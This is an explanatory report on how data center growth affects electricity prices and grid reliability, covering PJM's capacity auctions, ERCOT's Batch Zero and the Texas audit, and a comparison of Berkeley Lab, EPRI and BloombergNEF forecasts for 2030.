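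PJM first forecasts the highest demand of that year and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It sizes the reserve so that a shortage should force it to cut off customers no more than once in ten years. Owners then set a price and offer their plants' accredited capacity. Customers can also offer to reduce their use on request. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all accepted bidders the price of the last offer it needs. Utilities and other electricity retailers cover the cost and pass it on to their customers.

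The price is in dollars per megawatt per day. At $325, a plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity earns about $59 million a year.

Because every plant receives the same price, a small increase in forecast demand can greatly increase the total cost. Suppose that owners offer 100 GW at $50, another 5 GW at $150 and a final 5 GW at $300. If PJM needs 103 GW, the price is $150 and the total is $5.6 billion a year. If PJM then adds 4 GW of planned data centers to its forecast, it needs 107 GW. This 4% increase in demand raises the price to $300 and the total to $11.7 billion.

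In this example, customers pay the higher price even if the 4 GW of data centers never open. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, so it has to decide which data centers to count while many are still only planned. The price rises a little less in the real auction than in the example, because PJM uses a sloping demand curve and buys somewhat less capacity when the price is high.

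### Recent auctions

The table gives results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
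| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

Data centers were only one reason for the ninefold jump in capacity prices in 2025/26. PJM changed its accreditation method for that year, which reduced the capacity that many plants could sell. Dominion's area also joined the auction after several years of arranging its own supply.

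PJM's last two auctions fell short of its reserve target, by 6,517 MW in December 2025 and by 6,831 MW in July 2026. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the December shortfall to a surge in data center demand combined with supply chain problems. PJM (2026) says the July shortfall will not necessarily cause blackouts, but it would have to run the grid in 2028/29 with thinner reserves and more risk.

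PJM had agreed with the region's governors and FERC on a price cap and floor, and the price in the last three auctions was at or near the cap. Without these limits, PJM estimates, the July price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, for a total of $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, because PJM had already accepted nearly every offer it could use.

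High prices are meant to attract new plants, but new and expanded plants supplied only 525 MW in the July auction. One reason is that PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year, which is less than the current wait for a gas turbine. PJM acknowledges that a price cap can also discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how many data centers will open and because PJM may soon change the market's rules.

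Wholesale electricity in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to Utility Dive (2026). Based on the auction totals in the table, higher capacity costs would account for roughly $7 billion of that $23.5 billion increase.

### Data centers' share of the cost

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, compares the cost of each capacity auction with what it would have been without data centers. By that measure, data centers caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July 2026 total, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). They caused $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the combined cost of the last four auctions.

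In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, Utility Dive reported. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that developers had not yet built but that might open in time for the delivery year.

The share fell from about 54% in the first two of the four auctions to 39% in the last two, but this probably doesn't mean that data centers matter less. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it, so the measured cost stops growing while the shortage gets worse.

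The monitor's estimate depends on an assumption about how power plant owners would have behaved without data centers. Lower prices might have led some of them to close old plants, which would have pushed prices back up. The $29.4 billion is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the effect.

SemiAnalysis regards the design of PJM's capacity auction as the main reason that power bills in the region rose by about 20%. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

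The two explanations are compatible. Data centers raise the demand forecast, and the auction's design determines how much a higher forecast costs everyone else. If Boswall and colleagues are right, better modeling would lower costs without canceling any data centers, but it would not supply the power new ones need.

### Data center growth and new power plants

In December 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that PJM would have 31 GW of data centers by 2030. It compared this with the 28.7 GW of new generation that the EIA expected over the same period, and concluded that data center growth was "colliding with grid realities". The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness does not mean that demand and supply are nearly balanced.

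The 31 GW total for 2030 includes about 16 GW of data centers that were already in place at the end of 2025, so the growth would be about 15 GW. The 28.7 GW counts only new plants, so new generation would be almost twice the new demand.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. The 28.7 GW is presumably the plants' full rated output. PJM counted the plants and other resources offered in its July auction at an average of about 78% of their rated capacity. At that rate, 28.7 GW would count as about 22 GW, and much less if most of the new plants were solar farms. Some of the new capacity will also replace plants that close, and other customers' demand may grow.

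The data center figure is also out of date. If BNEF's forecast for PJM rose in July by the same 52% as its national one, it is now about 47 GW, and the growth from 2025 is about 31 GW instead of 15 GW. Data centers would not all draw their full capacity at once, and some would use on-site gas, but growth of that size would still probably use up all the accredited capacity of the new plants. The comparison is about right for BNEF's current forecast, though it was too pessimistic for the December one.

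### The effect on electricity prices

In a May 2026 study in *Environmental Research Letters*, Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University and his colleagues estimated how data centers and cryptocurrency mines will affect the cost of power by 2030. They modeled which power plants would meet the demand in several existing forecasts, with and without federal clean energy incentives like those that Congress has largely repealed.

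Average wholesale costs rose by 6% to 29% nationally, according to Bove (2026), in *Americans' AI hate wave might just be gathering steam*. In Virginia, the cost of generating electricity rose by as much as 57%. (EPRI's highest estimate of data centers' share of the state's electricity is also 57%, but this is a coincidence.)

Virginia does worse than the country as a whole because it has so much new demand and is slow to build renewables. In the model, its old fossil fuel plants stay open longer and it imports more power from neighboring states, which raises prices in those states too. Nationally, gas supplies about 70% of the additional electricity without the incentives, but about 41% with them, when wind supplies 29% and solar 15%.

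The 57% increase is the top of a range and applies only to generation costs, not to a whole electricity bill, which also covers power lines and other costs. If generation made up half of a household's bill, that increase would raise the bill by about 28%. The national range is wide largely because forecasts disagree about how many data centers will open, so the study's results depend on the accuracy of the forecasts it uses.

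The industry replies that data centers can lower rates, and there is good evidence that they once did. An EPRI working paper found from utilities' records for 2015 to 2024 that each doubling of data center capacity reduced average retail prices by 3.5%, or by about 6% when measured across a whole state. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains that much of a utility's cost is fixed, so each customer pays less when that cost is spread over more sales.

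Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the utility has enough spare capacity in its plants and lines, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on new equipment to serve the data center, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. If it spends the money but the data center never opens, the other customers pay 13 cents.

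PJM had spare capacity for most of the period EPRI studied but no longer does. The capacity price was $28.92 for the delivery year that began in June 2024, near the end of EPRI's data, and has been more than nine times as high since. The working paper is therefore weak evidence about the 2030s in Virginia, where growth requires new plants and lines. Asa Watten, a co-author, told Fortune that data centers could raise prices in future if utilities build for demand that does not appear.

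Rogelberg reports that residential electricity prices in Virginia rose by more than 13% in the year to mid-2026. The increase has several possible causes, so it does not by itself show how much data centers contributed.

### Who pays, and who gets power

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because the auction charges all customers the same price. He wants data centers to arrange their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay for data centers that never open.

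PJM has instead tried to buy extra capacity on top of the normal auction through a "backstop" purchase originally meant to cover the 6.8 GW shortfall. Offers were due from September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).

By early November, PJM's planned capacity purchase had shrunk. Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who said it could be as small as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. If that figure is right, the lower forecasts cut the planned purchase by about 90% within a few months.

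The cuts support Bowring's argument that customers should not have to pay for such uncertain forecasts. They are weaker evidence about BNEF's forecast, as is the drop in AEP Ohio's queue, because BNEF starts from its own list of projects.

PJM scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026. It is the last of the four auctions subject to the price cap and floor. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until data centers were removed from the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

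PJM also has not settled which customers should lose power first in a shortage, because FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers in October. PJM has since proposed a one-year study process that could reduce delays but would not settle who pays.

Virginia has more direct control over what Dominion charges. In August 2026, the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to the data centers that cause them. The commission may later consider extending the policy to equipment farther from the data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*).

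The order can protect other customers from the cost of a line or substation that mainly serves one data center. It does not affect the capacity price, which PJM sets for the whole region under federal supervision. A Virginia household could therefore avoid paying for a data center's power line but still pay more because of the plants needed to supply the data center.

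## Texas and the ERCOT grid

BNEF forecasts that data centers will use 22% of the electricity on the ERCOT grid by 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). The firm's previous forecast was also furthest off in ERCOT. BNEF had expected 7.4 GW of data centers there by the end of 2025 but now estimates there were 8.9 GW, Utility Dive reported. That is 20% more than expected, compared with 16% for the whole country.

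BNEF has not said publicly how much data center capacity it expects in ERCOT in 2035, but the 22% share implies roughly 22 to 27 GW. ERCOT's customers use about 480 TWh a year. At 60% utilization, 8.9 GW of data centers use about 47 TWh of that, or nearly 10%. If other customers' use stays flat, data centers would need about 122 TWh to reach a 22% share, or 22 GW of capacity at 62% utilization. If other use grows by 2% a year, they would need 27 GW.

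In December 2025, BNEF forecast that Texas would have 14 GW of data centers in 2035, according to Axios' *the data center boom upwardly revised* (2025). Texas already had 8.9 GW, so the forecast implied that developers would add only about 5 GW in ten years. Raising the Texas forecast by 83%, as BNEF did with its national forecast, gives 26 GW, which is within the range calculated above.

With 22 to 27 GW of data centers, ERCOT's share of US data center capacity would fall from 19% to 11–14%. This is surprising because many observers had expected Texas to overtake Virginia as the largest market, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes. BNEF may expect ERCOT's other customers, such as factories and oil fields, to grow much faster than assumed here, which would leave room for more data centers within the same 22% of ERCOT demand. The 22% may also exclude electricity that data centers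 generate on site.

Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment to data centers, expects far more growth. Based on a survey of utilities and developers, it forecasts that Texas data centers will need more than 40 GW from the grid by 2028, up from a peak of about 8 GW in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune. That would add nearly 11 GW a year in one state, more than BNEF thinks the US grid has ever connected in a year. The survey probably measures developers' ambitions better than what they will build.

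### Why developers choose Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, with only a few small links to the rest of the country. The state therefore regulates its own wholesale electricity market, and ERCOT can change most of its rules without approval from FERC. But ERCOT can import very little power in a shortage.

ERCOT also has no capacity auction like PJM's. Plant owners earn most of their money by selling electricity, so they depend on high prices when supply is tight. The wholesale price can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 500 MW plant earns $2.5 million an hour, or about $60 million in 24 hours, which is roughly what PJM would pay the same plant for a year of capacity at $325 per MW-day.

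Texas generates more electricity from gas, wind and solar than any other state and has ample land and pro-business policies, according to the University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology. Texas counties have little power over land use, so rural projects need few local permits. New power plants can connect fairly quickly because ERCOT doesn't usually make them wait for distant transmission upgrades. If the lines are congested, ERCOT tells plants to produce less.

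Some developers save time by converting former cryptocurrency mines into AI data centers, because a mine already has a large grid connection, which can take years to obtain. BloombergNEF found that these sites are closer to cities and fiber routes. The buildings usually need better cooling and more reliable power before they can house AI servers.

Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, began as a bitcoin-mining company. The campus, which was still under construction in August 2026, uses on-site gas as well as the grid. The whole facility would draw about 1,150 MW, equal to 13% of the data center capacity BNEF counted in ERCOT at the end of 2025. BNEF's 1.5 GW error for ERCOT is only a little larger than that, so a few large projects opening early or late can greatly affect a forecast for the state.

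### The queue of large customers

ERCOT's queue of large customers grew from 226 GW in November 2025 to more than 438 GW by mid-2026, when data centers made up nearly 90% of it, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT defines a large customer as a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW. A company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

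The table shows the queue on July 28, 2026, using figures that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, presented to state legislators. It groups projects by whether they qualified for Batch Zero, ERCOT's new process for studying connection requests together. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) describes the figures as preliminary.

| Status | Projects | Power requested | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|---|
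| Eligible, with capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 GW | 13% |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 5% |
| Eligible for a share of remaining capacity | 127 | 114 GW | 23% |
| Not eligible, technical model missing | 47 | 20 GW | 4% |
| Not eligible, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 55% |
| Total | 688 | 498 GW | 100% |

More than half of the requested power came from projects without a qualifying study. Even the 65 GW in the first row includes many unbuilt projects. BNEF counted 8.9 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, less than 2% of the queue.

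There is a similar gap at Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area. At the end of September, data centers had asked Oncor for 293 GW, almost nine times its record peak demand, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Oncor submitted only 45 GW to Batch Zero, and about 10 GW of that was already connected. That 10 GW is more than BNEF's figure for all of ERCOT, probably because it includes other large customers and power that sites are allowed to draw but do not yet use.

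James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, a large owner of Texas power plants, said speculation by developers had inflated queues, especially in ERCOT (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* also cautions that the queue does not predict what developers will build.

### ERCOT's own forecast

ERCOT's long-term forecast relies partly on what utilities report about future customers. In April 2025, those reports implied a peak demand of 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT also produced a discounted forecast of about 145 GW. For this version, ERCOT assumed that large projects would open about six months late and that new data centers, like existing ones, would draw only about half of the power they requested.

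Even the discounted forecast implied that peak demand would grow by about 60 GW in six years, from a record of 85.5 GW. That growth includes demand from factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary customers, but it is several times the 13 to 18 GW of new data centers that BNEF's 22% share implies by 2035.

The discount for unused power also does little to correct for projects that never open. If ERCOT counted half of the roughly 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero, it would still add more than 100 GW, which exceeds its record demand of 91.1 GW, set on July 22, 2026. A realistic forecast therefore needs a separate discount for cancellations, like the completion rates in BNEF's base case.

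### Senate Bill 6

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to protect the grid while attracting large customers. Developers of new sites of 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas. The disclosure rule should help utilities find duplicate requests within the state, but it does not cover requests in other states.

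The law also requires large sites that connect after 2025 to be able to cut their use in a grid emergency. If new data centers were drawing 10 GW during a 5 GW shortage, ERCOT could in principle cover the shortage by cutting their supply before any household lost power.

Another provision covers data centers that want to buy power directly from an existing plant next door. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*, ERCOT must study the arrangement and the Public Utility Commission of Texas must approve it if the plant was operating on its own by September 1, 2025. Without this rule, a 1,000 MW plant could commit 800 MW to a data center and leave only 200 MW for everyone else in an emergency. New plants are exempt, which gives developers a reason to add supply.

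The law has not visibly shortened the queue, which more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026. There is also no good evidence yet that the law has sped up connections. It may be too early to judge, because the commission's detailed connection standards were still a proposal in April 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

### How Batch Zero works

ERCOT used to study large customers one at a time. It designed its rules for 40 to 50 of them and then received 225 new requests in a single year, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. Each new project could also force ERCOT to repeat its studies of projects further along, because they relied on the same transmission lines.

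Batch Zero, which the commission approved on June 18, 2026, is the first round of a process for studying projects together. Projects that have already passed certain studies keep the capacity they were promised. ERCOT calls these projects "base load", a term that elsewhere in the industry means the minimum demand on a grid. Projects that have completed some of their studies compete for the remaining capacity, and each may receive all, part or none of what it requested. All other projects must wait for a later batch. ERCOT planned to accept applications for the next batch in summer 2027.

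The study sets how much power each project can get in each year from 2028 to 2032. Suppose three 500 MW data centers need the same lines, which can carry another 900 MW in 2028 and 1,500 MW after an upgrade in 2030. ERCOT could give each data center 300 MW in 2028 and the full 500 MW in 2030. Under the old process, the first two applicants might have taken all 900 MW, and the third would have had to wait for the upgrade.

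Developers must then post financial security and prove that they control their sites. ERCOT originally set the deadline for June 2027. This step is likely to remove more speculative projects than the study, because it requires developers to risk substantial money.

Batch Zero also has two options for data centers that need less from the grid. A data center with its own power plant can request a smaller connection. For example, a 1,000 MW site with 700 MW of reliable on-site generation might need only 300 MW of transmission capacity. Or a data center can accept a flexible connection, which lets ERCOT reduce the site's consumption when nearby lines are congested.

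### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data center projects before advancing their requests. Abbott wrote that projects found to violate state requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). He also alleged that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

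ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day and later said it would approve no large data centers until after the November midterm elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. On September 3, ERCOT told utilities which projects had conditionally qualified, Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) reports. Developers and utilities then had to submit sworn statements and supporting documents. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit in December.

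BNEF estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers in ERCOT, or nearly 20% of the US pipeline, according to POWER Magazine's *Batch Zero*. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports BNEF's estimate that this could cost those projects up to $15 billion.

If 49.8 GW is nearly 20% of BNEF's US pipeline, the whole pipeline is a little over 250 GW, about half the size of ERCOT's queue alone. In the base case, developers add 147 GW by 2035, which suggests that BNEF expects slightly under 60% of the pipeline to be built by then. That share is lower if the 147 GW includes projects that companies have not yet announced.

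If developers finished 60% of the 49.8 GW, they would add about 30 GW in ERCOT. That is well above the 13 to 18 GW calculated from the 22% share, so BNEF may discount Texas projects more heavily than others. Faster growth in other customers' electricity use could also explain the difference.

As of early December 2026, Batch Zero had not sped up connections. BloombergNEF concluded in its November study of grid policy that the process "has yet to produce evidence of positive impact". This is unsurprising, because even before the audit, ERCOT did not plan to allocate any capacity until spring 2027. The audit has slowed connections so far, but if it removes many speculative projects, the remaining ones could move faster later.

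### Reserve margins after 2028

ERCOT's reserve margin, like PJM's, is a percentage of peak demand:

reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A grid with 115 GW of available capacity and peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15%. If data centers add 10 GW to the peak and new plants add only 5 GW of capacity, the margin falls to 9%.

In December 2025, BloombergNEF warned that ERCOT's reserve margins could become risky after 2028. Its forecast already assumed that solar power in Texas would triple within a decade and that battery storage would grow from 10 GW to 40 GW by 2035.

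If all 40 GW of batteries could run for four hours, they would store 160 GWh, enough to meet ERCOT's current average demand for about three hours. That would be very useful on a hot evening but not nearly enough for a winter storm lasting several days, when wind output may also be low.

Demand now looks higher than when BloombergNEF gave its warning. ERCOT's record peak rose 6.5% in July 2026, and BloombergNEF's implied forecast for Texas data centers has risen more than half. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, expects demand on its system to grow 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centers (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

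Batch Zero should reduce the risk by limiting how much power new customers can draw each year. But ERCOT bases those limits on what its transmission lines can support, so they do not guarantee that there will be enough power plants. Senate Bill 6 gives households more protection in a generation shortage because it requires new data centers to cut their use in emergencies.

ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) estimates the risk of emergencies under conditions such as low wind, but ERCOT publishes it only two months ahead, so it can't show whether BloombergNEF is right about 2028. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the pause on new connections could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast and reliability assessment. BloombergNEF's warning is plausible, but whether it proves right depends on how many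 data centers connect and how many plants investors build.

### Who bears the risk in Texas and Virginia

In Virginia, customers bear much of the risk that expected data centers never open, because PJM buys capacity in advance based on its demand forecast. In return, PJM can try to secure supply before customers need it.

In Texas, investors in power plants bear more of that risk. If they build for data centers that never open, the extra supply lowers electricity prices and their plants earn less. Customers may benefit for a while, but they can still end up paying for unneeded transmission lines because utilities recover those costs through regulated charges. The financial security that Batch Zero requires should reduce the risk to customers if it is large enough to cover the upgrades.

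The danger for Texas customers is greater if the data centers do open and investors have not built enough power plants. Wholesale prices would rise sharply when supply is tight, and ERCOT could import little power to prevent outages. Speculative requests make a shortage more likely, because investors who doubt that the requested projects will be built may wait for proof of demand. A data center with a connection and finished buildings can start within months, while a new gas plant takes about four years.

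## Berkeley Lab and EPRI: two public forecasts for 2030

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and EPRI published estimates in 2026 of how much electricity data centers will use in 2030. Berkeley Lab's central estimate is 11.8% of US electricity, and EPRI's three scenarios give 9%, 13% and 17%. BNEF's figure for the same year is about 12%. Unlike BNEF, Berkeley Lab and EPRI publish their main assumptions, so outsiders can see how much each assumption affects the result.

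### How Berkeley Lab builds its estimate

Smith and colleagues count equipment instead of buildings. They buy data from market research firms on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year and expect to ship through 2029 or 2030. From these shipments they work out how many machines are running:

servers in use = last year's servers + new shipments − servers that reach the end of their life

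They assume that AI servers last five years. On that assumption, the number in use grows from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030. There would also be about 30 million ordinary servers in 2030.

The next step is to estimate each server's average power:

average power = (working power × share of time working) + (idle power × share of time idle)

Smith and colleagues use "utilization" to mean the share of time a server is working, not the share of a data center's capacity in use. They assume that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time. For servers running finished models, they assume only 20% in 2030, because companies need enough machines to meet peak demand. An idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power.

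A hypothetical AI server with a rated power of 10 kW draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. It averages 6.8 kW if it trains models and 3.2 kW, less than half as much, if it runs finished models.

Finally, Smith and colleagues add storage and network equipment, then multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year and by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include cooling and electrical losses. They expect the national average PUE to fall from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030 as efficient AI data centers make up more of the total. AI servers would use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030.

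### Berkeley Lab's results

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) gives the current share as roughly 4.5%. Both figures are well below BNEF's 5.9%, mostly because the estimates have different dates. Berkeley Lab expects 22% growth in 2025, which gives about 234 TWh, or 5.6% of the 4,195 TWh the country used that year.

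For 2030, the central estimate is 649 TWh. The table shows what happens when Smith and colleagues change their assumptions.

| Change from the central case | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
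| Servers running AI models are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All low assumptions combined | 521 TWh | 9.5% |
| All high assumptions combined | 843 TWh | 15.3% |

The largest single change comes from the servers that run trained models, and there is little measured data about them. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that these servers might draw 50% of their rated power when idle, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original assumption of 20%. The higher scenario uses 30%, and also assumes that the servers are busy 30% of the time instead of 20%. It has the same machines as the central case, so electricity use could be 20% higher than in the central case without any additional data centers.

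Smith and colleagues do not model shortages of grid power or a sharp change in the market, so actual use could fall outside the range of 9.5% to 15.3%. For example, use could fall below 9.5% if chips sit in warehouses because data centers can't get power.

The lab's previous report, from 2024, gave only a range and stopped at 2028. The new central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, falls in the middle of that range, although several assumptions changed substantially. Smith and colleagues now count custom AI chips and use the higher power ratings of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, both of which raise the estimate. They also cut the assumed utilization of servers running finished models from 40% to 20% and the assumed life of AI servers from 5.7 years to five, which lowers the estimate.

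### EPRI's three completion rates

EPRI starts with projects, as BNEF does. It divides data centers that have not opened into those under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning, then assumes that developers will complete a share of each group by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists these shares.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
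|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

In these scenarios, data centers use roughly 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. The high figure for 2030 is about twice the low one, even though EPRI uses the same list of projects for both.

To see how much the completion rates matter, suppose a 100 GW pipeline has 20 GW under construction, 30 GW in advanced planning and 50 GW in early planning. EPRI does not define "most", so the low scenario below uses 80%.

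| Stage | Announced | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 20 GW | 16 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| Advanced planning | 30 GW | 7.5 GW | 22.5 GW | 30 GW |
| Early planning | 50 GW | 0 GW | 5 GW | 15 GW |
| Total | 100 GW | 23.5 GW | 47.5 GW | 65 GW |

At 60% utilization, the new data centers would use about 124 TWh a year in the low scenario, 250 TWh in the medium and 342 TWh in the high. The high figure is almost three times the low one, though both are based on the same announcements. Projects in advanced planning account for more than half of the difference.

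The result also depends on how EPRI classifies each project. Moving 10 GW from early to advanced planning would raise the medium total by 6.5 GW, even if the projects themselves had not changed. Purely speculative announcements have less effect. Another 50 GW of early-stage projects would add 5 GW to the medium scenario and nothing to the low one.

EPRI presents these as scenarios and does not identify a most likely outcome, so the medium case is not necessarily its best guess. Thomas Wilson, an EPRI executive, said there was "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed" (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

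The rates are also more demanding than they look. According to the American Public Power Association, they describe projects that are "fully operational by 2030". If "fully operational" means full load, many of the projects would have to open by 2027, because cloud companies' data centers in Dominion's territory take three to five years to reach full load.

EPRI's low scenario for 2030 already looks unlikely. Berkeley Lab's central case reaches about 300 TWh in 2026 and would pass 380 TWh around the end of 2027. Growth would have to slow sharply within the next year or so for EPRI's low figure to be right.

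### Comparison with BloombergNEF

The published shares are close, but they are percentages of different totals. Smith and colleagues take total US electricity use from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Their 11.8% implies a total of about 5,500 TWh in 2030. Customers other than data centers would use about 4,850 TWh of that, 24% more than they used in 2024, which is a much faster increase than the EIA projects. NERC's total may include more data center demand than Berkeley Lab expects. If so, other customers' growth is smaller and the data center share should be higher than 11.8%.

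EPRI's shares and TWh figures imply that customers other than data centers will use about 3,850 TWh in 2030, roughly what they use now. This is approximate, because EPRI separately estimates that total demand will grow 2% to 3.6% a year, which implies a larger total. If other customers use 3,850 TWh, data centers' 13% share in the medium scenario is about 575 TWh.

The last column of the table puts all three forecasts on the same basis. We assume that other customers use 4,130 TWh in 2030, up 0.9% a year from 2025. The data center electricity use shown for BNEF is the range calculated earlier from its forecasts of share and capacity.

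| Source | Electricity use in 2030 | Published share | Share on the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) | 13.6% (11–17%) |
| EPRI | about 575 TWh (380–790) | 13% (9–17%) | 12% (8–16%) |
| BNEF | 526–610 TWh | about 12% | 11–13% |

Berkeley Lab's central estimate is a smaller share of US electricity than EPRI's medium estimate as published, but a larger share when both are calculated from the same US total. The Berkeley Lab, EPRI and BNEF forecasts still agree fairly well. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is 6% to 23% above the figures calculated for BNEF.

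The difference in totals may also explain why BNEF's 12% seemed slightly low for 118 GW of capacity. If BNEF uses a total as high as NERC's, 12% is about 660 TWh, and its data centers would run at 64% of capacity, within the 59% to 69% range that BNEF assumed in December 2025.

The capacity figures are compatible too. Blanford and colleagues put the capacity of computing equipment in 2030 at 56 to 132 GW. Adding 30% for cooling and other losses gives about 73 to 172 GW for whole facilities, and BNEF's 118 GW is near the middle of that range. Scott (2026) reports in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* that data centers draw an average of 45 GW in EPRI's low scenario and 94 GW in its high one. Those averages are 55% to 62% of whole-facility capacity, similar to BNEF's implied utilization.

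The three sources do not count exactly the same facilities, however. EPRI includes cryptocurrency mines, and Berkeley Lab excludes them.

BNEF seems more optimistic than EPRI about the newest projects. Between December and July, BNEF added 101 GW to its pipeline and raised by 34 GW the capacity it expects developers to build from 2026 to 2030. If all the new projects were in early planning, applying EPRI's medium rate to them would add about 10 GW by 2030, and applying its high rate would add about 30 GW. Some of the new projects are probably further along, and BNEF may have raised its estimates for older ones, but 34 GW is still a large increase for a pipeline that grew mostly through early-stage proposals.

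### What the agreement is worth

Berkeley Lab's estimate is the more useful check on BNEF's because Berkeley Lab counts chips and BNEF counts projects. Duplicate project announcements or a mistake about server lifetimes would therefore affect only one of the two estimates. When both methods give similar answers, a large error of either kind is less likely.

EPRI's agreement with BNEF is weaker evidence than Berkeley Lab's, because EPRI used a method similar to BNEF's and gave a range wide enough to fit very different forecasts. In January 2026, BNEF expected data centers to use around 400 TWh in 2030, and its July forecast implies as much as 610 TWh. Both figures fall within EPRI's range, but only the July figure falls within Berkeley Lab's.

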